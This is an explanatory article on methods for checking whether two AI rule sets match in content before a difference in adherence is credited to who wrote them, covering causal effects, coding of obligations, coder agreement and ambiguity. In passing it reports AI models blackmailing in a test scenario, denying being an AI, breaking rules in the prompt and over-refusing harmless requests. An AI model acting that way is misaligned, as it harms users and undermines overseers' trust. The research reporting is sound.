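# Checking that two AI rule sets match in content before crediting a difference in adherence to who wrote them

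## Why rule sets must be compared before their authorship is credited

A *rule set* is a written list or document that describes how an AI system should behave. Examples include a constitution that sets out a model's values, a specification that a developer publishes for its models, and a system prompt, which is the standing instruction an operator places before every conversation. Staff may write a rule set alone, members of the public may vote on its principles, or the model that will have to follow the rules may help to draft them. The *authorship process* is who wrote the rules, who else took part, and what procedure they followed. Two processes rarely produce the same text, so when a system follows one rule set better than another, the difference in text alone may explain a result that would otherwise be credited to the process.

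### How rules reach a model and how researchers score adherence

The simplest way to give a model rules is to put them in its prompt, where they take effect at once and leave the model itself unchanged. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as a purchasing assistant. The system prompt included an environmental regulation that required purchases above $1,000 to go to certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much as the others.

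Training is the slower way to give a model a rule set. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a method in which a model learns to apply a written set of principles to its own outputs, with AI-generated critique and revision replacing or supplementing human labels. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution. According to the company's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including conversations where it might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Future versions of Claude can then train on that material, so the text affects them through many examples derived from it.

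*Adherence* is the share of applicable checks in which the system does what the rule requires. Okamoto and colleagues could score it without much argument because the assistant either picked a certified vendor or did not, but most rules need a judge. In *SpecEval* (2025), judge models read a statement from a developer's specification, along with positive and negative examples, and give each response a yes-or-no rating. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) split documents into smaller units called *obligations*, the smallest parts of a rule that a system can follow or break separately. They write four test prompts for each obligation, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. A judge model then returns one of four verdicts: compliant (0), marginal (0.5), violation (1) or not applicable, which is excluded from the score. Obligations in mandatory language get a weight of 5.0 and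 softer ones 1.5, and the final score is one minus the weighted average violation.

Adherence scores depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer re-scored the same responses with two further judges, the tested models kept their order, but a single model's score varied by as much as 0.22. The stable order of models does not guarantee that two documents would keep their order under a different judge.

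A hypothetical example shows the problem with crediting authorship before comparing the rule sets. A shop has two rule sets for its support assistant. Staff wrote set A with the model, and it has 24 rules in 600 words. Staff wrote set B alone, and it has 19 rules in 450 words. Adherence is 86% for set A and 81% for set B, so the manager concludes that the model's participation raised adherence by five percentage points.

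Suppose that 19 of the rules in set A require the same things as set B, that the assistant follows those rules 81% of the time under either set, and that the shop checks every rule equally often. If the assistant never breaks the five extra rules, adherence to set A is (19 × 81 + 5 × 100) / 24, or about 85%. Four points of the hypothetical five-point gap would then come from five easy rules, with no improvement in how well the assistant follows the shared ones.

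### From authorship to behaviour

The authorship process affects behaviour through the text it produces. It influences which situations the rules address (*coverage*), how fully they state their conditions, thresholds and exceptions (*specificity*), and how much reasonable readers disagree about what they require (*ambiguity*). It also influences their length and whether they contain a *conflict*, a case in which the system cannot follow two of the rules at once. These differences can be large. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that a constitution Anthropic built from public input overlapped only about 50% with the company's own.

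Changing the text in turn changes behaviour, even when the change looks stylistic. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compares several phrasings of policies for coding agents. With the model claude-opus-5, compliance was 78.0% for direct instructions and 64.2% for conditional phrasing, while adding a reason to the direct instruction made no significant difference (77.2%). The gap of nearly 14 points between direct and conditional phrasing is well over twice the gap in the invented shop. Wording alone produces some variation in any such comparison, and researchers can measure how much by testing a set of paraphrases.

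Researchers can also easily change a rule's content when they mean to change only its wording. Okamoto and colleagues varied how they framed the purchasing regulation and describe its content as constant. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor in 100% of trials when the regulation was framed as a command, and in 40% when it was framed as a neutral statement of fact. But the neutral wording they quote only reports that the state has enacted a regulation covering such purchases. A strict reader could deny that this sentence requires anything, in which case part of the drop comes from a change in what the rule demands.

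Authorship might also affect behaviour without passing through the text. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives exact definitions for the two paths. Adapted to rule sets, let Y(p, t) be average adherence when authorship is set to process p and the rules' text is t, and let T(p) be the text that p produces. Let m be drafting with the model and s be drafting by staff.

- Total effect: Y(m, T(m)) − Y(s, T(s))
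- Controlled direct effect at text t: Y(m, t) − Y(s, t)
- Natural direct effect: Y(m, T(s)) − Y(s, T(s))

The total effect is the difference between the two processes when each produces its own text. The shop can use it to decide whether to draft its next rules with the model. The controlled direct effect is the difference when both processes produce the same fixed text, so it shows whether the assistant would have behaved differently had the same words come about in another way. Pearl quotes a court that asked the same kind of question about hiring, which was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The natural direct effect is the effect of adding the model's participation while keeping the text that staff would have written anyway. It is what the shop would gain by involving the model and then discarding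 every edit the model suggested.

In a nonlinear system, the controlled direct effect can vary with the level at which the experimenter holds the intermediate variable, which here is the text. Participation might matter more for a vague rule, which leaves room for interpretation, than for a precise one, so the shop would have to test it on both texts. Natural direct effects are hard to estimate in medicine because the same patient would have to go through both conditions. They are easier to estimate with language models because an experimenter can restart the same model from the same state as often as necessary.

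A finding that participation in writing the rules has no direct effect on adherence does not rule out an indirect effect, in which participation affects adherence by changing the text. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the controlled direct effect cannot capture the indirect effect.

Recovery from a disease means the same thing in both arms of Pearl's drug trials, but adherence to set A and adherence to set B are measured against different rules. The five points in the invented example are therefore not yet even a clean estimate of the total effect. The shop would first need a common set of checks, or some correction for how hard each rule set is to follow.

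### How authorship could matter when the text is the same

Authorship can affect a model separately from the text only if some record of it reaches the model. A model whose weights have not changed carries nothing from one fresh session into the next. If the shop pastes set A into the system prompt without saying who wrote it, the assistant is in the same state as if staff had written the same 600 words, so authorship has no direct effect. Set A may still suit the assistant better because its phrasing is close to the model's own habits, but that is a property of the text, even if human readers would not notice it.

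The easiest record of authorship to produce is a statement that the model took part. Two experiments show that telling a model it produced something can change what it does. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and presented a position the model had not favoured as a previous answer. GPT-4o came to prefer that position in 91% of cases when the answer was described as its own, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. In five newer models, the gap between "self" and "another AI" was much smaller, between 5 and 27 points. Most of the effect came from the word "your". In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong answer after the model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Adding a note that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session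 raised the rate at which models abandoned the right answer by 7.1 points on average, with a range from 0.5 to 18.7.

Both experiments hold the words fixed and vary only their source, as a test of direct effects requires. Neither measures whether a model follows rules, and giving way on a moral dilemma differs from applying a refund policy a thousand times. Wang and Koch also fabricated the previous answers in their experiment, so the label had an effect without any actual participation. A shop that found such an effect would learn how a sentence in its prompt changes the model's behavior, but little about the value of drafting rules with the model.

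Rule sets sometimes include statements about who helps write them. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic commits to working with Claude to update the norms it is trained on, and to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. Comparing this document with one that lacks such passages therefore varies both content and attribution. It is also imprecise to say that "the model" participated, since the input Anthropic sought came from earlier versions of Claude.

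The drafting conversation, left in the model's context, is a stronger record. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures, in 22 open-weight models, how a model's own answer to one question influences its answer to the next, for instance from "Is chess a sport?" to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Within each model, the effect depends on a single direction in the model's internal representations, shared across topics. So a model that has argued for a rule earlier in the same context might well apply it more consistently. But a drafting conversation also contains reasons, examples and rejected versions, which give the model more guidance than the rules alone. A fair test would show both models the same conversation but tell one of them that another author wrote it.

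Developers could also train a model on the drafting records, but no experiment described here does this. The closest evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why*, where Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories of well-behaved AIs. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. These results indicate that text about a rule set can change behaviour in a lasting way. They don't show whether it matters that the text records the model's own participation, and the documents also conveyed a good deal of content. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught facts about the constitution better than the same material in chat form, which is the form a drafting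 record would usually take.

### Is clarity a confound or part of the effect?

Suppose that drafting rules with the model makes them clearer, because the model points out terms it cannot apply, and that models follow clearer rules better. Should a comparison match the two rule sets on clarity?

A model that helped write its rules may follow them better because taking part made it more inclined to, as some claim, or because the rules are clearer. If clarity is the cause, a good editor could have produced the same benefit without consulting the model. An old study of human work, *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* by Latham, Steele and Saari, made a similar distinction. It compared people who had helped set their own goals with people who were assigned equally difficult ones. Participation did not improve performance once difficulty was equal, and people with hard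 assigned goals did better than people who had set themselves lower ones.

The objection is that the model's participation, rather than an editor, produced the clear text. Clarity is then one of the ways participation improves adherence, so matching the rule sets on clarity removes part of the benefit and makes it look small. Similarly, a study could wrongly find that a drug has no effect if it compared only patients whose blood pressure the drug had left unchanged.

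Matched and unmatched comparisons are both valid, but they estimate different effects. A matched comparison estimates the effect of participation in writing the rules through routes other than the matched features, while an unmatched comparison estimates its total effect. It is a mistake to treat an unmatched difference as evidence of willingness to follow the rules, or a matched null result as evidence that participation is useless.

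However, clarity counts as a benefit of participation only if participation tends to make rules clearer, and a single pair of rule sets cannot show this. Set A in the invented example might be clearer because of the model, or because the person who drafted it happened to write well. Distinguishing these explanations would require several rule sets from each process. Some differences also arise from outside the process. If the manager had given the staff who wrote set B a stricter word limit or a shorter list of topics, those limits would be confounds, and even someone who wants the total effect should remove them. A workable test is whether a feature was settled before drafting began or arose during it.

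Clarity may also affect the score without changing the assistant's behavior. A judge model has to interpret a vague rule before applying it, and could score more leniently or more severely than it would with a precise one. This could account for some of the apparent benefit or harm of clear rules.

### COCOA: rules and model that develop together

The effects of content and process are hard to separate when both change at once, as they do in COCOA, a training method presented in *Governance in Motion* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, EMNLP 2025). The constitution starts out empty. A model called the Actor answers prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, and a second component, the Guider, selects the existing rules most relevant to each prompt. A third, the Judger, assesses the answer. If the answer fails, the Judger writes a new rule and the Actor tries again with that rule in view. Successful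 second attempts become training data for the Actor, and the new rule enters the constitution. Rules and model both change after every batch of 1,024 prompts. After this stage, the constitution stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the Actor further against it.

The Actor, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 77.76% to 90.64% on the safety benchmark SafeRLHF and from 0.741 to 0.935 on StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. It also refused more harmless requests, which lowered its score on XSTest, a test for such refusals, from 92.8% to 82.4%. All of these scores measure safety rather than adherence to the constitution's own rules.

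Much of the gain comes from the finished text itself, at least on some measures. When Huang and colleagues gave the original, untrained Actor the relevant rules in its prompt, it reached 87.46% on SafeRLHF. That accounts for 9.7 of the 12.9 points gained, or about three quarters. On StrongReject, the same step produced a little under half of the gain. Four other models that were not involved in developing the rules also improved on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness when they received the rules in their prompts, though two of them got worse on a test of social bias.

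The remainder cannot be credited to co-development, because it also includes the ordinary effect of training. Isolating co-development would require training another copy of the original Actor for just as long on the same prompts, with the finished constitution in place from the first batch. Huang and colleagues did not run that comparison, and they thought it too difficult to make a fair comparison with Constitutional AI, where the principles are fixed in advance. The word "participation" also needs care here, because the Actor's contribution was its mistakes, while the Judger wrote the rules.

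## Splitting rule sets into obligations and coding them by hand

The most direct way to find out whether two rule sets require the same things is to have people read both and compare them item by item. Social scientists call this coding, which means sorting pieces of text into categories by following written instructions called a codebook. Coders split every rule into obligations, decide which obligations appear in both sets, and calculate how closely they agreed with each other. They split the rules, though comparing them whole would be quicker, because a single rule often contains several obligations and the other set may include only some of them.

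### Splitting a rule into obligations

Coders need to know what parts a rule has before they can split it. The Institutional Grammar, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for analysing laws and social norms, offers a ready list. Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, describes the current version and applies it to a traffic rule, that drivers must stop their vehicle in front of the line when the light is red:

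- *Actor* (the grammar's own term is "attributes"): who the rule applies to, here drivers.
- *Deontic*: whether the rule requires, forbids or permits the action, here "must".
- *Aim*: the action, here stopping. It may have an *object*, here the vehicle.
- *Conditions*: when the rule applies (the light is red) and any limits on how to carry it out (in front of the line).
- *Sanction* ("or else"): what follows if the actor does not comply. This rule states none.

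Every such rule needs an actor, an aim and conditions. If the text gives no conditions, the coder records that the rule always applies. This default matters when coders later match obligations, because "apologise to the customer" looks much like "apologise to the customer if the order is late" but covers far more conversations.

In a rule set for an AI system, the actor is almost always the system, and few rules name a sanction, so most differences between two sets will be in the aims and conditions. Coders should attach each definition to the rules it affects and not count it as an obligation. For example, an assistant cannot follow or break the sentence "a gift order is one sent to someone other than the buyer", but the sentence changes what every rule about gift orders requires.

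Suppose the invented shop has this rule: "If an item arrives damaged or more than ten days late, apologise and offer a refund or a replacement." It contains four obligations.

| Actor | Deontic | Aim | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | must | apologise | item arrived damaged |
| Assistant | must | offer a refund or a replacement | item arrived damaged |
| Assistant | must | apologise | item arrived over ten days late |
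| Assistant | must | offer a refund or a replacement | item arrived over ten days late |

Two actions joined by "and" are two obligations, because the assistant could do one without the other, for example by apologising and then offering nothing. Two actions joined by "or" are one obligation, because doing either one, such as offering a refund or offering a replacement, satisfies the rule. Conditions work the other way round. "Damaged or late" gives two obligations, because the assistant might handle damaged items correctly and ignore late ones, whereas "damaged and late" would give one.

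This way of counting differs from the Institutional Grammar. Frantz splits a rule that officers must either warn or fine a driver into two linked statements, which suits a study of how complex a law is. In a study of adherence, the same split could lead a judge to mark an officer down for doing only one.

Coding every clause is slow, and some comparisons do not need it. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how open-source software projects document their roles, reduces the grammar to four headings: scope, privileges, obligations, and criteria for promotion or demotion. These headings are enough to check whether two documents cover the same topics, but they are too coarse for the shop, where two rules may differ in only one condition.

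Language models make it cheaper to split rules in full. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on US rulemaking, used a model to extract obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions from about 40,000 regulatory documents for a total of $67.60. Its extraction instructions separate a parent statement, which gives the general obligation, from child units, which give its thresholds and conditions. Human coders can do the same and count at either level. If a model makes the first split, a person should still check each unit against the original sentence in case the model dropped a qualifier.

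### Writing the codebook and coding blind

The codebook has to define in advance what counts as one unit and what counts as an obligation. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and language models labelled evaluative language, but their agreement was too low for the labels to be useful for training a classifier. The researchers attributed part of the problem to the guidelines. Annotators had labelled whole sentences when shorter passages might have worked better, and the guidelines didn't make clear whether implicit evaluations counted.

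A rule against discussing other people's orders implies that the assistant should check who is asking, and coders will differ on whether to record that as a second obligation unless the codebook tells them. The codebook should also say how to handle repeated obligations and sentences that only give a reason for a rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) sets a demanding standard by including a rule in its codebooks for classifying conversations with AI systems only if some boundary case would be unresolved without it. Its harassment codebook still runs to more than 300 lines.

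Counting the word "must" can't replace this judgement, because it would miss obligations such as "Refunds go back to the original card". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, observe that mechanical rules of this kind are easy to replicate but typically end up measuring something other than the concept the researcher intended. The instructions for *DOCKET* therefore include any language that functions as a requirement, whether or not it contains a verb like "must".

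Nakamura and colleagues also found evidence that the codebook matters. They had three doctoral students, 13 language models and a pool of crowd workers use identical codebooks to classify texts from 14 published political science studies, 100 from each. Disagreement was concentrated on the same texts in all three groups. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among the students and between students and models. Low agreement is therefore a reason to check the instructions and the text before blaming the coders. But these were yes-or-no classifications of ready-made texts. Deciding where one obligation ends and the next begins is probably harder, so the shop should expect more disagreement.

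Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample first, then revising the codebook based on the results. The invented shop has only 43 rules, so a sample would use up much of the material. Its coders would do better to practise on another company's rules.

Coders should not know which set the model helped to write, since someone who expects participation to produce better rules may read that set more generously. The shop can remove titles, dates and references to the drafting, give the sets neutral names, and choose coders who wrote neither. The coders should also work separately. Coders in the political science study did not discuss even the difficult cases, because discussion would have created shared interpretations that were not in the codebook. Blinding can still fail if coders recognize a model's style in the rules it helped to draft. The shop can check by asking them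 afterwards to guess which set is which, though two coders would both guess right a quarter of the time by chance.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Splitting and matching need separate agreement figures. For splitting, the coders do not yet have a common list of items, so their decisions can be compared at every place where a split is possible, such as each "and", "or" and full stop. They then settle on one list of obligations. For matching, each coder decides whether each obligation in set A has a counterpart in set B. A reasonable definition of a counterpart is an obligation with the same actor, deontic and aim, and with conditions that cover the same cases. In real work, obligations that share an aim but differ in their conditions deserve their own category, but the example below uses only yes and no.

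Two coders will agree on some items by luck, so the raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues use, also works for more than two coders:

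α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between coders on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement that the overall mix of labels would produce by chance. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

In the invented example, both coders find a counterpart for 20 of the 30 obligations in set A, and both find none for 6. They disagree on the other 4, two in each direction. Raw agreement is 26/30, or 87%. Each coder answered "yes" 22 times and "no" 8 times, so chance agreement is (22/30)² + (8/30)², or 61%. Kappa is then (0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) = 0.66, and alpha is also 0.66. It is not unusual for kappa or alpha to be this far below raw agreement. The human coders in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) agreed on 79.2% of their labels, with an average alpha of only 0.585.

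Both measures can be misleadingly low when two rule sets match almost completely, which is the result the shop hopes for. Suppose each coder finds one obligation in set A without a counterpart, but they pick different ones. They agree on 28 of 30 items, or 93%. But two people who each answer "yes" 29 times out of 30 would agree 94% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.03. *Who Annotates in NLP?* reports the same problem with alpha for rare categories. Researchers comparing well-matched rule sets should publish the full counts next to the coefficient so that readers don't mistake a good match for bad coding.

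The coders should calculate agreement before they discuss anything. They then go through the disputed items and write down the reason for each decision, and a third person decides any they cannot settle. In the invented example, they accept two of the four disputed matches, which brings the total to 22 shared obligations.

### Calculating overlap and coverage

The invented set A yields 30 obligations and set B yields 26. With 22 shared, 8 appear only in A and 4 only in B, so the two sets contain 34 different obligations between them. Three percentages describe the match:

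- Overlap: shared / (A + B − shared) = 22/34 = 65%
- Share of A that B covers: shared / A = 22/30 = 73%
- Share of B that A covers: shared / B = 22/26 = 85%

The overlap figure is symmetric, so the two coverage figures are needed to show which set leaves more out. A short rule set that repeats part of a long one can have low overlap with it, even though the long set covers everything in the short one. The formulas also require each obligation to have at most one counterpart. If one obligation in A corresponds to two in B, the coders should split the one in A.

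If the coders had rejected all four disputed matches, overlap would be 20/36, or 56%. If they had accepted all four, it would be 24/32, or 75%. Reporting "65%, between 56% and 75% depending on four disputed items" is therefore much more informative than reporting "65%" alone. Nakamura and colleagues propose similar bounds for statistical work on coded texts, based on how far language models disagree.

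The earlier arithmetic showed that easy extra rules in set A could account for most of the shop's five-point gap in adherence. The coding identified the extra obligations, so the shop can leave them out of the scoring and compare both sets on the 22 shared obligations. If the gap is still five points, easy extra rules did not cause it by raising the average. But the eight extra obligations were still in the prompt during the test and may have affected how the assistant handled the other 22. Matched obligations can also differ in how precisely they are worded.

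### Collective Constitutional AI

The 50% overlap mentioned earlier, between Anthropic's constitution and one built from public input, comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained.

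The researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups like over statements that a large majority likes but a minority rejects.

For comparison, the researchers used the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, which they called the Standard constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95. Two people independently split the public statements into ideas and resolved their differences by consensus. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". The resulting Public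 constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the Standard one.

The two documents contain equal numbers of ideas but differ in how much they emphasize them. The Standard constitution repeats ideas, using the word "harmless" six times. The researchers merged duplicates in the Public constitution so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight, although several of the final principles still cover truthfulness.

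To compare content, members of the team independently tagged each principle with a one- or two-word summary, such as "objectivity", then looked for tags in common and settled the edge cases together. For example, they narrowly decided that a public principle about sexual harassment matched a Standard principle about responses that are "insulting, harassing, or hateful". They counted roughly 50% overlap in concepts.

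That figure is hard to compare with the shop's 65%, because Huang, Liao and colleagues do not give a formula for it. If it means that half of the 95 ideas in each constitution had a counterpart in the other, overlap as calculated above would be only a third. If it means that shared ideas made up half of all the different ideas in the two documents, each constitution would cover two thirds of the other. The coding was also not blind, since the person who led the comparison had helped to prepare the public constitution.

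The training, by contrast, was tightly controlled. The team trained one model on each constitution with the same pre-training data, human feedback data, prompts, hyperparameters, number of steps and random seeds. They then ran the same tests on both models.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
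| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. (The original table labels that row "harmfulness", but the discussion treats a higher score as better.) On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time.

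The models differed more on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The Public model showed less bias in all nine social categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with US opinion surveys, neither model leaned further towards one political side than the other. The Public model resembled every political group slightly less, by two to three percentage points, and the researchers thought this was because it more often declined to give opinions.

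With everything else in the training held constant, the constitution's text is the obvious explanation for the difference in bias, although with only one training run for each constitution, some of the difference could be chance. But the design does not separate the effect of public authorship from the effect of content. The Public constitution has a principle favoring responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and the Standard one does not. If that principle reduced disability bias, it would presumably have done the same if an Anthropic employee had written it. The training described gave the model no information about who wrote its principles, so the public could influence it only through the text. To test for any other effect of authorship, the researchers would have needed a staff-written constitution with the same content as the public one.

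The public asked for that principle, so its benefit counts towards the total effect of public authorship. But the evidence for that effect comes from a single pair of constitutions, and the researchers shaped the public one through their choices about moderation, merging and the cut-off.

The two constitutions also differ in phrasing. Over half of the Public constitution's principles encourage something good ("Choose the response that is most friendly"), while the Standard constitution focuses more on discouraging bad behaviour. A coder who tags both "most honest" and "least dishonest" as "honesty" records a match and misses this difference. The deontic field of the Institutional Grammar would preserve it, because coders would enter one principle as a requirement and the other as a prohibition. The researchers noticed a similar contrast in the models' answers. When asked whether to ban dogfights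 to the death, the Public model's answer supported a ban, while the Standard model's answer gave no advice and changed the subject. Positive phrasing may have contributed to this contrast, but so may the half of the concepts that the constitutions do not share.

None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution, which Huang, Liao and colleagues left to future work. So the experiment cannot show whether a model follows principles written by the public better or worse than those written by a developer.

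### How the count depends on the split

The count of 95 ideas in Anthropic's 2023 constitution is one of several. The version that Huang, Liao and colleagues reprint has 58 numbered principles, and *SpecEval* tests the document as 49 statements. Counts for OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, vary even more. *SpecEval* divides the April 2025 version into 46 statements, while *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, by OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026), divides a later version into 225 "focus areas", each a clause that matters for behaviour. The Model Spec changed between the two counts, but its demands are unlikely to have grown fivefold.

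Claude's current constitution is harder to split than either. Anthropic wrote it largely to explain its reasons to the model and reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours, so coders have to decide when an explanation amounts to a requirement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers in March 2026 split the 30,000-word document into 205 rules and found that newer models, trained on the constitution, violated them less often than older ones, with the rate falling from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

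That is about one rule for every 146 words. The invented set A has one obligation for every 20 words, and at that rate the constitution would contain 1,500. Much of the difference must come from the constitution's long explanations, but some comes from how finely the researchers chose to split the text.

A finer or coarser split can also change the adherence score. In the 205-rule study, Claude Opus 4.6 had seven confirmed violations. Four of them were the same behaviour, in which the model took on a human persona or another product's identity and denied what it was, but the researchers recorded each under a different rule. A coarser list would have merged these, leaving four violations in total. This does little harm when every model faces the same list, as the Claude models did, but it matters a great deal when comparing two documents, because the one with more finely split rules on a difficult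 topic will appear to have lower adherence.

Overlap is just as sensitive to how coders split the rules, even when the text of both sets stays the same. If the invented shop's coders had split each of the 8 obligations found only in set A into two and left the rest alone, overlap would have fallen from 65% to 22/42, or 52%. If they had instead split only the 22 shared obligations in two, it would have risen to 44/56, or 79%.

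The same coders should split both sets using the same codebook, and finish before anyone starts matching obligations, so that they cannot split rules more finely where they already see a difference. They can also report overlap separately for general obligations and for the thresholds and conditions beneath them. If overlap is much higher for the general obligations, the sets probably cover similar topics but differ in their details.

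Researchers can also weight each obligation by how many real conversations it applies to. If 8 obligations found only in set A concern gift cards, and gift cards come up in one conversation in a hundred, the sets match far better in practice than one would expect from an overlap of 65%. Splitting those obligations more finely would not change the number of conversations about gift cards.

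## Measuring specificity and ambiguity

Matched obligations can still differ in specificity and ambiguity. Coders can judge specificity from the conditions, thresholds and exceptions stated in the text. Ambiguity depends on how much readers disagree, so measuring it requires several readers and a set of cases.

A rule can be specific and still ambiguous. "Offer a refund if an order over $50 arrives more than ten days late" has two exact thresholds, but readers could disagree about whether the $50 includes postage and whether weekends count. "Never insult a customer" has no conditions, yet readers would seldom disagree about whether a reply complied with it. Adding detail often makes a rule less ambiguous, but each new term also has to be interpreted, so a measure of specificity can't replace a measure of ambiguity, or the reverse.

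### Counting what a rule states

Coders can score specificity by counting the conditions, numerical thresholds, exceptions and worked examples for each obligation on the list they already have. They should keep the four counts separate, because a threshold changes which cases the rule covers, while an example usually only illustrates the rule.

Suppose set A in the invented shop has the rule "Offer a refund if an item arrives damaged, for example with a cracked screen or a torn seam", and set B has "Offer a refund if an item arrives damaged". Each rule has one condition, no thresholds and no exceptions, but A has two examples and B has none. The coders would be right to record a match, since both rules cover the same cases, but the examples in set A still give the assistant more help.

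Dividing each count by the number of obligations makes rule sets of different sizes comparable. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) similarly divides the number of conditional branches in a law by the number of deontic statements. The EU's AI Act has 696 branches for 1,683 statements, or 0.41 per statement, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has 0.60. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has 952 branches for only 353 statements, or 2.70 per statement. The Korean law is the most specific of the three by this measure, but not necessarily the clearest, because it also has the most cross-references per article, and a reader has to follow them to know what an article requires.

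Counting a rule's conditions treats each one as equally informative. *Ravestate* (2023), which describes a dialogue system, gives an example in which two rules have three conditions each, so counting cannot determine which one should handle the question "Do you like games?" The system instead weights each condition by the negative logarithm of the share of rules that contain it. With logarithms to base 2, a condition found in half of the rules adds 1 bit, and a condition found in one rule out of 32 adds 5. In a shop's rules, a common condition such as "the customer has placed an order" would add much less than a rare one such as "the order is a gift."

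Automatic scores need some care. A prompt in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has a language model count names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, and divide the total by the number of words. On a rule set, this method would count "ten days" but miss "damaged" and "unless the customer has opened the box". It would also give a rule a lower score if it came with a long explanation.

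### Measuring disagreement between readers

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure ambiguity by showing several readers the same rule, prompt and response, and asking each whether the response complies. If P(y) is the share of readers who give verdict y, their disagreement about rule c in case s is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

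D_c(s) = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts. Entropy is 0 when all the readers agree and reaches 1 bit when they split evenly between two possible verdicts. If four of five readers think the response complies and one does not, the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives 0.97 bits. Averaging the entropy over many cases gives a score for the rule, and averaging the rule scores gives a score for the set.

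The two rule sets need panels of the same size, because small panels understate disagreement. If one in ten readers in a large population would dissent, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but panels of five would average only 0.32. The panels also need the same list of verdicts, because adding "does not apply" as a third option raises the maximum entropy from 1 bit to 1.58.

Some disagreement comes from the models rather than the rule, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had models score the same news summaries several times. Two runs of GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, gave different scores about 25% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. To avoid counting this noise as ambiguity, a team could ask each reader model the same question several times and use its most common verdict.

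### How five models read 56 rules

He et al. paraphrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules beginning "Your response must". They drew 5,000 test cases from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. As readers, they used five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama). To save computation, they compared all 56 rules on 1,000 of the cases, then studied the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

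For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the tested conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule requiring responses to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in only 24% of conversations about a rule requiring responses to discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty.

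The equality rule probably scores so badly because most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the models could answer only yes or no. One model might fail a recipe for not mentioning equal rights, while another passes it because it violates no rights. This ambiguity is real, but it is about when the rule applies, not what counts as discrimination. Adding a "does not apply" verdict would let researchers distinguish the two kinds of ambiguity.

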